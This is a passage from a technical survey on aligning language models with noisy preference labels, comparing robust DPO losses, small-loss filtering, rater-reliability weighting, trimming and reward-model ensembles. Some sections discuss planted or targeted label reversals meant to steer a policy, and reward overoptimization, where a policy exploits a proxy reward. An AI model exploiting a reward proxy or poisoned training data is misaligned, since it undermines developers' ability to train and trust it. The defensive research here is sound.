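| Noise correction (rDPO) | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Label smoothing subtracts 0.2 from DPO's gradient weight at every margin, and noise correction adds 0.33. Under either method, the labels that most contradict the model still have the largest gradient weight. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO responds more strongly than DPO to wrong labels as well as correct ones, and they rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. Only the sigmoid loss removes the extra influence of labels that contradict the model.

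### Human errors in image labels

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested robust training methods on labelling errors made by people. For its dataset, CIFAR-10N, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, for three cents per ten images. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority of three was wrong 9% of the time. In a harder version, the researchers used a wrong label whenever at least one worker had given one, which raised the noise rate to 40%. They trained the same kind of network with each method and measured its accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

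| Method | Correct labels | Majority of three | One worker | Worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | 93.0% | 88.2% | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Label smoothing | 94.8% | 91.6% | 89.8% | 82.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 94.9% | 92.0% | 90.3% | 83.0% |

Forward correction uses an estimated table of how often people confuse each pair of classes to convert the network's predictions into the labels people would probably give. Negative label smoothing subtracts the loss for other labels, as rDPO does. Ordinary and negative smoothing change the loss in opposite directions, yet each gained about five points over cross-entropy on the worst labels. They also gained about two points on correct labels, so part of the improvement is unrelated to noise. Some methods that also set aside suspicious labels during training reached nearly 93%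 on the worst labels.

To test whether human errors affect training differently from random ones, Wei and colleagues created artificial errors with the same rates of confusion between classes, but spread them at random over the images in each class. Cross-entropy scored 6 points higher when trained with the artificial errors than with the first worker's labels, and 9 points higher than with the worst labels. For forward correction, the differences were 5 and 7 points. People make mistakes on misleading images, and the networks memorised those mistakes more readily than random ones. The 9-point difference probably exaggerates the effect, because picking the worst of three labels concentrates the errors on difficult images.

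On CIFAR-100N, a version with 100 classes and 40% noise, the differences between losses were small. Cross-entropy scored 55.5%, label smoothing 55.8% and negative smoothing 58.6%. Some of the labels counted as wrong were reasonable, such as "man" for a photo of a man holding a flatfish.

Robust losses may only delay the memorisation of wrong labels. Hu and Ma trained networks with two well-known robust losses on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100N. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise as the networks began to fit the wrong labels.

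### Preferences with random errors

Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a small language model, continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier as the source of truth, kept only pairs of reviews with a clear difference, and reversed 40% of the labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, rDPO scored 0.99 when trained on these noisy labels, DPO 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model instead, noise correction scored 0.94, label smoothing 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78.

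Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit counted as better. They trained a network on 10,000 pairs for a hundred passes, long enough to memorise them. Without added errors, the network picked the larger digit 90% of the time with the logistic loss and 91% with the sigmoid loss. With 40% of labels reversed, accuracy fell to 58% with the logistic loss and 69% with the sigmoid loss. The unhinged loss reached only 78% even without added errors.

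Llama 3.2 3B was then trained for one pass on 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For each of 1,024 prompts, GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answer with a reference answer. The table gives the share of prompts on which it preferred the model's answer. ROPO is an earlier robust method, and only its loss, a mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses, was used here.

| Loss | Anthropic-HH, no added noise | Anthropic-HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added noise | UltraFeedback, 40% |
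|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss performed best at 40% noise. On UltraFeedback, it led DPO by 5 points at that noise level, but it already led by 3 points with no added errors, so only about 2 points of the lead came from tolerating the reversed labels. The researchers generated answers with ten random seeds but report no repeated training runs, so their significance tests may miss variation between training runs.

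rDPO did no better than DPO, although Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true noise rate. The short training may be the reason. Margins start at zero, where rDPO and cDPO differ from DPO only by making every push larger or smaller by the same factor. Common training algorithms largely cancel such a factor. The losses differ more once margins have grown, and one pass gives the model little opportunity to memorise individual labels.

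DPO itself lost only about 5 points when 40% of labels were wrong. This fits Im and Li's proof that a policy early in training tolerates random errors well if the model's internal features clearly separate the two kinds of example. If the separation is poor, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the bound for rDPO. Changing the loss does not restore the information that random errors destroy.

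Im and Li checked this on two datasets of statements that fit or don't fit a described character. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average features of fitting and non-fitting statements were 18.3 apart for a character willing to make "acausal trades" and 5.1 apart for one who wanted to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the first dataset withstood more noise, while accuracy on the second began to fall almost linearly at a lower noise level. The pattern held for DPO and two alternatives, IPO and SLiC. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two kinds of statements better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse at both.

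Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a robust loss if it is poor. The test takes little compute, but judging whether a statement fits a character is much simpler than comparing two long answers. The test also can't identify which labels are wrong.

### Why a single noise rate misdescribes preferences

All of these guarantees use one noise rate for every comparison, but people make more mistakes when their preference is slight. If errors were independent, the consistency rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would correspond to noise rates of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones.

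An average error rate can therefore be correct for the dataset but wrong for nearly every comparison in it. Suppose half the comparisons are easy, with 10% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 30% wrong. The average is 20%, so the developer sets ε to 0.2 in rDPO. This correction is too weak for the hard half, where the average corrected loss is lowest at a margin of log 5, or about 1.6, although clean labels would set no limit. The same correction is too strong for the easy half, where the average corrected loss has no lower bound, so margins can grow without limit even if the model memorises nothing.

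Symmetric losses handle uneven noise better. If a comparison has its own error probability e, its average loss is (1 − 2e)ℓ(m) plus a constant, as derived earlier, so it counts for less as e grows. As long as every e is below one half, a model that orders all pairs correctly by a wide margin still has the lowest risk. Where e exceeds one half, the weight is negative and the model learns the wrong answer.

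Nishimori and colleagues prove that errors favouring one position, such as the response shown first, are equivalent to uniform noise, because swapping two responses reverses the label. Their example, a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's regardless of quality, is less convincing. A reward model can detect GPT-4's style in the text, so those errors depend on the content and can train the model to reward that style.

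Labels alone also can't distinguish errors from real disagreement. If 70% of labels in a group favour response A, it may be that 70% of people prefer it and all the labels are correct, that everyone prefers it and 30% of the labels are wrong, or that about 83% prefer it and 20% of the labels are wrong. These cases call for different rewards but produce the same data.

### A separate error rate for each comparison

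Xu and colleagues replace the single rate with an estimate for each comparison. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the given label being the true preference, and e is the estimated chance that someone reversed it, their loss is

−log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

This is forward correction with a different rate for every example. If e is 0.2, the gradient on a comparison's margin has magnitude 0.12 when the margin is −3, compared with 0.95 under DPO. At e = 0.5, the comparison has no effect. Above 0.5, training moves the margin in the other direction, as if someone had flipped the label back.

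Training alternates between the language model and a small logistic regression that estimates e from features such as response length. Both learn from the same labels, so when the language model is wrong, the estimator may treat a correct label as a mistake. The proof that the estimator converges assumes that the language model already predicts people's true preferences. In one test with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 97 to 99% when the estimator had a warm-up period and 77 to 85% when it did not.

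For the main experiments, Xu and colleagues created a random rule based on the same kinds of features and reversed the labels of all pairs that scored above a threshold. They then measured how often the trained policy identified the better response in clean test pairs. These are the results for Pythia 1B on UltraFeedback:

| Loss | No added errors | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
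| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Separate rate for each comparison | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels wrong, rDPO did worse than guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B at the same error rate, separate estimates raised accuracy to 79%, from 65% with DPO. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 68.5% of the time, compared with 56% for DPO.

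These errors are much more harmful than random ones, because nearly all labels in some regions of the data are wrong, leaving few correct ones to offset them. They also suit the new method unusually well, because a logistic rule produced them and the method uses logistic regression to detect them, although the researchers limited the regression to length features to make the test harder. Without added errors, Pythia's answers on UltraFeedback won 66.9% of the time with the new loss and 67.0% with DPO. So the experiment shows that the method can undo a regular pattern of errors, but gives little evidence that real raters' mistakes follow one.

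### Robust losses on the ten thousand comparisons

Version (a), with 2,000 random errors, fits the assumptions exactly. The bound for rDPO suggests that the 10,000 comparisons are about as useful as 3,600 clean ones. Ordinary DPO should also get most of the order right, so a robust loss helps mainly against memorisation.

None of these losses uses the rater's identity, so if the careless raters in version (b) received a random share of the work, the losses treat the data exactly like version (a). The data are again worth about 3,600 clean comparisons, compared with the 6,000 that remain after screening.

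The result in version (c) depends on which comparisons the raters' bias towards length affects. If every comparison in which the shorter answer is better has the same 40% chance of a wrong label, a model that judges quality correctly matches 8,000 labels, while one that counts words matches 7,000, and a symmetric loss favours the first. But the bias more likely decides comparisons between answers of similar quality. If most labels on those are wrong, a model that gives longer answers a small bonus fits the data better than an accurate one, and all three repairs favour it. Estimating separate error rates doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues' estimator uses the absolute difference in length, so it can't learn that labels favouring the longer answer are more likely to be wrong.

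Under the sigmoid loss, labels that strongly contradict the model's preferences have little effect on training. But in DPO every margin starts at zero, so the 50 planted comparisons in version (d) initially have as much effect as any others. Label smoothing limits their margins to 1.39, which still favours the attacker's response. rDPO initially gives them more weight than DPO does (0.83 instead of 0.50), and it gave almost no protection in PoisonBench.

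## Dropping or down-weighting examples during training

For a given comparison, every loss that depends only on the margin m moves the parameters along the same line. Such losses differ only in how hard they push, which acts as a weight on the comparison. Ou and Zhang (2023) rewrote most common classification losses in terms of these weights in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the given label, cross-entropy has a weight of 1 − p and mean absolute error has a weight of p(1 − p). Cleaning assigns fixed weights, 0 for a deleted comparison and 1 for a kept one, while a robust loss assigns a weight that depends on how well the model currently fits the label.

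Repeatedly filtering out high-loss examples amounts to training with a robust loss. A developer might delete every comparison whose loss exceeds a threshold λ, refit the model on the rest, and reapply the threshold to the whole dataset, so that some comparisons return. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015) proved in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* that this procedure minimises the capped loss min(L, λ). If each kept comparison contributes its loss to a total and each deleted one contributes λ, refitting lowers the total by reducing the loss on the kept comparisons. Reapplying the threshold lowers it further, because every comparison then contributes the smaller of the two amounts. With the logistic loss and a λ of 2, a comparison has no effect while its margin is below about −1.85.

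The weights a loss gives to examples change during training, so its robustness depends on timing as well as on its formula. Ou and Zhang found that networks learn correct labels faster than wrong ones, and that robust losses widen this gap by giving more weight to labels the network already fits fairly well. They could make a robust loss vulnerable to wrong labels, and make cross-entropy look robust, by changing only the learning-rate schedule.

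### Small-loss selection and Co-teaching

Neural networks usually learn the general pattern in a dataset before they memorise exceptions, so a low loss early in training is a sign of a correct label. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, used this to filter each small batch of images by loss. They kept every image at first, then dropped a steadily growing share over the first ten passes through the data, until that share equalled the proportion of wrong labels. With 45% of labels wrong, they then kept about 70 images from each batch of 128.

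A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. Training on a wrong label lowers the loss on that label, so the network selects it again. Han and colleagues therefore trained two networks from different random starting points. Each network selected the images with the smallest losses for the other to train on. The two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so a wrong label that one selects may still have a high loss in the other.

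The experiments used handwritten digits and compared the method with self-paced MentorNet, an earlier method in which a network's mistakes in selecting examples feed back into its own training.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Self-paced MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| 50%, random | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 45%, each digit confused with one other | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

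Most of the gain came from selecting examples with small losses. Exchanging data between two networks made a large difference only when the errors followed a pattern. At 20% random noise, two methods that model the confusion between classes reached 98.3% and 98.8% accuracy, better than small-loss selection with or without the exchange. Co-teaching was also given the true noise rate, which a developer would have to estimate.

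Small-loss selection works less well against planted data. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) examined 500 planted images and found that only 8% made the attack succeed when a network was trained from scratch. Those images did not have unusually high losses, so dropping the highest-loss images removed many clean ones and missed the harmful ones. Their method, EPIC, instead drops images that push the parameters in a direction few others in the class share.

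### Hölder-DPO

Under DPO, a label keeps nearly its full weight however strongly the model contradicts it. Statisticians call a method redescending if the influence of a data point falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO all lack this property, and propose a loss called Hölder-DPO that has it. The loss has one setting, γ. At the default of 2, the loss for a single comparison is

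2p³ − 3p², where p = σ(m)

and the force on the margin is 6p²(1 − p)². That is 0.375 at a margin of 0 but only 0.01 at −3, where DPO's force is 0.95.

At this setting the loss is also symmetric, since its values at p and 1 − p add up to −1. Uniform random errors therefore don't move its minimum, and the same is true of the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss is also redescending, because its gradient falls to zero at very negative margins, so being redescending is less unusual than the paper implies.

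Hölder-DPO's more distinctive use is finding wrong labels. After training, a label that the model has ignored has a p close to zero, so the developer can rank comparisons by p and flag the lowest. To decide how many to flag, Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the share of the data that the model explains. For γ = 2, their formula reduces to

ξ = (mean of p) × (mean of p²) / (mean of p³)

and the estimated noise rate is 1 − ξ. If p is 1 for 80% of comparisons and 0 for the rest, ξ is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.8, which correctly gives 20% noise. But close calls also lower ξ. Suppose no label is wrong, and p is 0.9 for half the comparisons and 0.5 for the other half because people really are divided on them. Then ξ is 0.87, and the formula reports 13% noise.

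In a test with 10,000 pairs of film reviews, 40% of which had reversed labels, Hölder-DPO estimated the noise rate at 24%. About 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong, so it found roughly 2,200 of the 4,000 errors. With γ set to 6, the estimate rose to 41% and the method found about 3,400 errors, but 17% of the flagged labels were correct. The best γ depends on the true noise rate, which the developer is trying to estimate. Still, the default setting gave better models than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and one other robust variant at every noise level in this test.

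The estimated share of wrong labels in the unaltered Anthropic-HH data was about 25%. This is close to the quarter of labels flagged using reward gaps and a committee of reward models, though all of these methods may count close calls as errors. In many of the comparisons that Hölder-DPO flagged, both responses gave information in reply to a harmful request. Fujisawa and colleagues removed the flagged comparisons and trained plain DPO on the rest. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses more often than those of Hölder-DPO trained on all the data, so on this dataset Hölder-DPO was more useful for filtering the data than for training on all of it.

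### RE-PO and the reliability of each rater

Hölder-DPO weighs a label only by how well the policy fits it. *RE-PO* also takes account of who gave it. If η is the rater's estimated reliability, the probability that the label is right is

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Dawid and Skene used this calculation to combine raters, but here the policy takes the place of the other raters. For a rater with η = 0.8, w is 0.8 if the policy assigns the label a probability of 50%, and falls to 0.17 if that probability is 5%.

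Training alternates between two updates. The first trains the policy on the given label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w. The second moves η, the rater's estimated reliability, towards the average w of that rater's labels. For DPO, the force on the margin is w − p, which is positive whenever η is above one half. A doubtful label from a mostly reliable rater therefore loses influence but never pushes training towards the opposite response, although the paper describes a low w as doing so. The force is the same as under Xu and colleagues' loss, except that RE-PO estimates an error rate for each rater instead of each comparison.

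This suits version (b) of the example dataset, in which a few raters click at random. Once the policy has learned the general pattern, about half of a random clicker's labels look right, so η settles at 0.5. Then w equals p, the force is zero, and the clicker's labels have no effect. The developer gets the benefit of screening without golden questions, provided the dataset records which rater gave each label.

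RE-PO's main experiments did not use this ability, because their data had no rater identities and the researchers treated all labels as coming from one rater. They measured success with length-adjusted results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. The method improved all eight combinations of two base models and four training objectives. The largest gain was from 28.5% to 35.5%, for Mistral 7B with DPO. In the same test, rDPO reached 28.1% and Hölder-DPO reached 30.1%.

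That seven-point gain depends heavily on the settings. The researchers also tried three other starting values for η and four other update speeds. With these settings, the win rate ranged from 30.1% to 33.4%. Every setting beat DPO, but a developer who can't tune on the final test should expect a gain of perhaps two to five points.

On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified raters, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B. These gains are no larger overall than those RE-PO achieved without rater identities. The paper doesn't compare using a separate reliability for each rater with using a single shared one on MultiPref, so it is unclear how much knowing the rater helped.

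### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

An attacker who knows that a learner trusts labels that fit well can plant such labels. Yang and colleagues, whose bound for DPO under reversed labels was discussed earlier with the other certificates, avoid this problem by ignoring fit. Their methods limit the damage any comparison could do if its label were reversed.

They consider log-linear policies, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let v be the features of the response labelled better minus those of the response labelled worse. At a margin of 1, the comparison pushes the weights in the direction of v with strength 0.27β. If the label is reversed, it pushes them the opposite way with strength 0.73β. The two strengths add up to β at any margin, so reversing a label shifts the gradient by exactly βv throughout training.

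The length of that shift, β‖v‖, is the comparison's score. The developer can compute it before training, and reversing the label does not change it. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of reversed labels the developer expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps them all but reduces their weights according to rank. With K = 100 and the paper's usual setting, the top comparison has a weight of 0.09 and the hundredth 0.98.

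Neither method tries to find the reversed labels, so both cause two kinds of error:

gradient error = bias from the defence + damage from surviving reversals

The bias exists even if every label is correct, because deleting comparisons changes what the model learns. If every feature vector has a length of at most 1, no score can exceed 2β. Deleting K of N comparisons therefore removes at most 2βK/N from the average gradient, and giving the remaining comparisons a slightly larger share changes it by at most the same amount again. Together, the bias is at most

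4βK/N

For β = 0.1, K = 100 and N = 10,000, this is 4 × 0.1 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.004, or 2% of the largest gradient a single comparison can have. The surviving reversals add at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the highest score left in the data. In this example, that bound is at most about 0.002.

The guarantee holds for any choice of K labels, but it does not show that trimming helps. By the same reasoning, K reversed labels shift the gradient of undefended DPO by at most 2βK/N, which is also 0.002. The guaranteed limit with trimming is three times as high because it also covers the bias. Trimming helps only if the actual bias is well below its bound and the attacker has chosen high-scoring comparisons.

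Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, reversing 30% of the labels, which they chose in three different ways: at random, by highest score, or to steer training towards a particular policy. The table gives the KL divergence between each resulting policy and one that plain DPO learned from the correct labels, so lower is better. The penalty in some rows discourages the policy's weights from moving far from their starting values.

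| Method | None reversed | Random | Highest scores | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

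Trim-K did best when the attacker reversed exactly the labels it deletes. The remaining 0.018 is all bias, since Trim-K gave the same figure when it deleted 48,000 correct comparisons from clean data. In the targeted attack, Trim-K deleted only 42% of the reversed labels and did worse than no defence. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement against this attack, and trimming added a little more.

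The no-attack column assumes that the developer knows there is no attack and sets K to zero. In practice, the developer has to guess K. In another experiment, on three datasets, an attacker reversed 20% of the labels. The researchers chose K by comparing each policy with the clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have. In eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was to delete nothing.

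The theory also doesn't extend to a full language model, where the effect of reversing a label changes as the model learns. Yang and colleagues tried a very small neural network on top of fixed features and found a similar pattern. Trim-K with the penalty came closer to the clean policy than the penalty alone (0.115 compared with 0.141), while Trim-K without the penalty did worse than DPO.

### When a high loss calls for more weight

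A high loss can mean that a label is wrong, or that the model has yet to learn something, such as how to answer a small group of users. Distributionally robust training is designed for the second case. It minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within some limit, rather than the average loss, in case rare prompts become common after release. The worst reweighting puts more weight on examples with high losses, while a noise filter drops or down-weights them.

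KLDPO and Dr. DPO, both in the table above, show the conflict. KLDPO gives a comparison more weight the higher its loss, while Dr. DPO gives it less, even though its name stands for "distributionally robust DPO". For example, two comparisons with margins of 3 and −3 have losses that differ by 3. If both methods use a temperature of 1, KLDPO multiplies the weight of the comparison with the −3 margin by about 20 relative to the other, and Dr. DPO divides it by about 20.

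At that temperature, which Yang and colleagues used, Dr. DPO's objective is minus the logarithm of the average p, so the policy that minimises it also minimises the sigmoid loss. Its poor result in the targeted attack, 1.066 compared with 0.289 for plain DPO, is therefore a reason for caution about redescending losses in general. Once the policy has learned the attacker's labels, the correct labels that contradict them have high losses and lose their influence. KLDPO stayed near 0.1 in every column, including the one with no reversed labels, so it resisted the attacks but never came close to the clean policy.

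Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, try to handle rare groups and wrong labels together by treating them at different levels. TPO sorts the comparisons into groups and gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, within a limit. It also makes small changes to the numerical representation of each prompt, in whichever direction raises the loss most. For individual labels, it assumes that an adversary could reverse a share ρ of them. Since L(−m) − L(m) = m, the worst case for a comparison is

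L(m) + ρ × max(m, 0)

The TPO loss is label smoothing with ρ in place of ε for positive margins, so it has the same best margin, and it is the DPO loss for negative margins. TPO therefore stops the policy from becoming too confident, but it does not reduce the weight of labels that strongly contradict the policy.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on data that differed from the training data in its groups, its prompts and the preferences behind its labels. For a small Qwen model, average accuracy rose from 82.6% with DPO to 85.3% with TPO, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 76.4% to 79.9%. Most of the gain came from perturbing the prompts, which alone gave 84.4% and 79.7%. Reweighting the groups alone did slightly worse than DPO.

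They also reversed training labels. When they chose the labels at random, rDPO did best, and TPO was generally better than DPO and about level with Dr. DPO. When they reversed the comparisons with the largest differences in reward, Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates and TPO did best at higher ones. Neither attack deliberately concentrated the wrong labels in one group, which would be the hardest case for TPO. If 10% of a group's labels are wrong at random, a model that doesn't memorise them has an average logistic loss of at least 0.33. If 40% are wrong, the minimum is 0.67. Group reweighting would then give more weight to the group with the most wrong labels, limited only by the cap on group weights.

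### Self-confirmation

A learner that selects its own data can discard examples it has not yet learned. Suppose 20% of 10,000 labels are wrong at random, and 500 of the comparisons are in a language that the starting model handles poorly. After a short period of training, the model fits the correct labels in the other languages and contradicts the 1,900 wrong ones. It still gives each response in the 500 about an even chance of being preferred, so their losses fall between those of the other two groups. If the developer drops the 20% of comparisons with the highest losses, the filter removes the 1,900 wrong labels and 100 of the 500. If the developer overestimates the noise rate and drops 25%, the filter removes all 500, including 400 with correct labels. The model then never learns from them, so their losses stay high and the filter keeps removing them.

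The same can happen to a rater with an unusual but sincere view. Suppose the policy gives each of that rater's labels a 30% chance of being right. If RE-PO starts with η = 0.9 and the policy stays the same, the first update lowers η to 0.79, and the next three lower it to 0.62, 0.41 and 0.23. Once η is below one half, w is smaller than p, and the policy starts to learn the opposite of what the rater said. In practice, the policy also learns from the rater's labels during these updates, which may stop the decline if the rater has labelled enough comparisons.

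RE-PO's estimates provably converge to each rater's true reliability if the policy already matches the true preferences. The researchers acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, which began with models that already followed instructions well. In a controlled test with two simulated raters, the estimates closely tracked the amount of noise they added to one rater's labels.

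Developers can reduce the risk of discarding rare but correctly labelled examples by waiting before they filter or by letting rejected examples return, but both precautions can also give the network more time to learn wrong labels. Self-paced learning, which Meng and colleagues analysed, starts with a low loss threshold and raises it so that harder examples gradually enter training. Co-teaching starts with all the data and drops more examples as training goes on, because a network that sees wrong labels for long enough will memorise them.

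A second network helps only if its errors differ from the first network's. In version (c), two networks trained on the same data could both learn to score longer answers higher. Each would then drop the correct labels that favour shorter answers, as happens with the reward gap, and pass the remaining examples to the other.

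## Ensembles of reward models

In an ensemble, the developer trains several reward models, usually on the same comparisons, and combines their scores into a single reward. Co-teaching also uses more than one network, but an ensemble does so at a later stage, when the policy is training against the reward. An ensemble can reduce the effect of wrong labels, but its main purpose is to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

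### Overoptimization with correct labels

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in an experiment with no wrong labels. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's gold score.

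They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses to each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64 responses and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score rose by

d(α − βd)

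where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then shrinks. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it reaches its maximum of 1.25 at about 1,400 responses per prompt, and choosing from more responses makes the result worse. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

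Part of the problem is a selection effect. If each proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, picking the highest score favours responses with large positive errors. When quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread, only half of the rise in the proxy score reflects better quality. This effect alone would slow the improvement but not reverse it, so the reversal suggests that the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the kind of text in the training data.

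Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. A larger policy did not overoptimize more, since the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score at any divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

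*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) predicts from theory that the largest possible gain from M comparisons grows roughly as the square root of log M, so going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by about 12%. In the same theory, the divergence at which a developer should stop optimizing grows with log M, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 units.

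They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted about as well. The curve kept its shape when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. In the theory, noise affects only the constant in front of the formula. Cleaning can therefore raise the best score a developer can reach, but the policy will still overoptimize if training continues too long.

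### Combining the scores of several models

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points tend to agree on responses like those in the data and disagree on unusual ones. If the policy finds a response that one model overrates, the others may still score it correctly. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores. The simplest is the mean. Worst-case optimization uses only the lowest score. The third method subtracts a penalty for disagreement, giving

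mean − λ × variance

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. The table uses a λ of 0.5, which worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n selection.

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.9 | 1.60 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
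| Response B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.40 | 1.2 | 1.39 |

Four of the five models score response B higher, but the fifth scores response A so high that the mean favours A. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty both favour B. Under the mean, a policy that raises one model's score by 5 points gains 1 point, so it can exploit a single faulty model. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one model scores the response correctly. However, one model that underrates a good answer can keep the policy from learning to give it. The variance penalty is less strict, but the developer has to choose λ.

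These rules also need the models' scores to share a zero point. Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its loss. A model that adds 10 would never have the lowest score, so it would have no effect on the worst-case rule. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

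### Results with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and five proxies. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. The researchers trained one set of proxies on correct labels and another after reversing 25% of the labels.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of small proxies scored up to about 30% higher on the gold model than the average single proxy. With 25% of labels reversed, the advantage grew to about 75%. Selecting by the worst-case or variance-penalised reward did not cause overoptimization in either case. Nor did selecting by the plain mean when the labels were correct, but with noisy labels the gold score eventually fell.

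Ensembles therefore gave some protection against label errors too, even though every member trained on the same wrong labels. This may be because random errors follow no consistent rule that the models could learn, so each model fits them slightly differently depending on its seed. Combining the scores would then cancel some of the difference.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy had a much lower gold score. Ensembles also helped when each reward model was almost as large as the policy, not only when it was much smaller.

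### Results with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, trained their reward models on comparisons labelled by people. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, which few developers can afford to do. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. This let them build ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds, or of five that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

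The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% of the time if they did not.

When one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice was 2.21 points better than a random summary by its own scores. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much of the overestimate as the others did.

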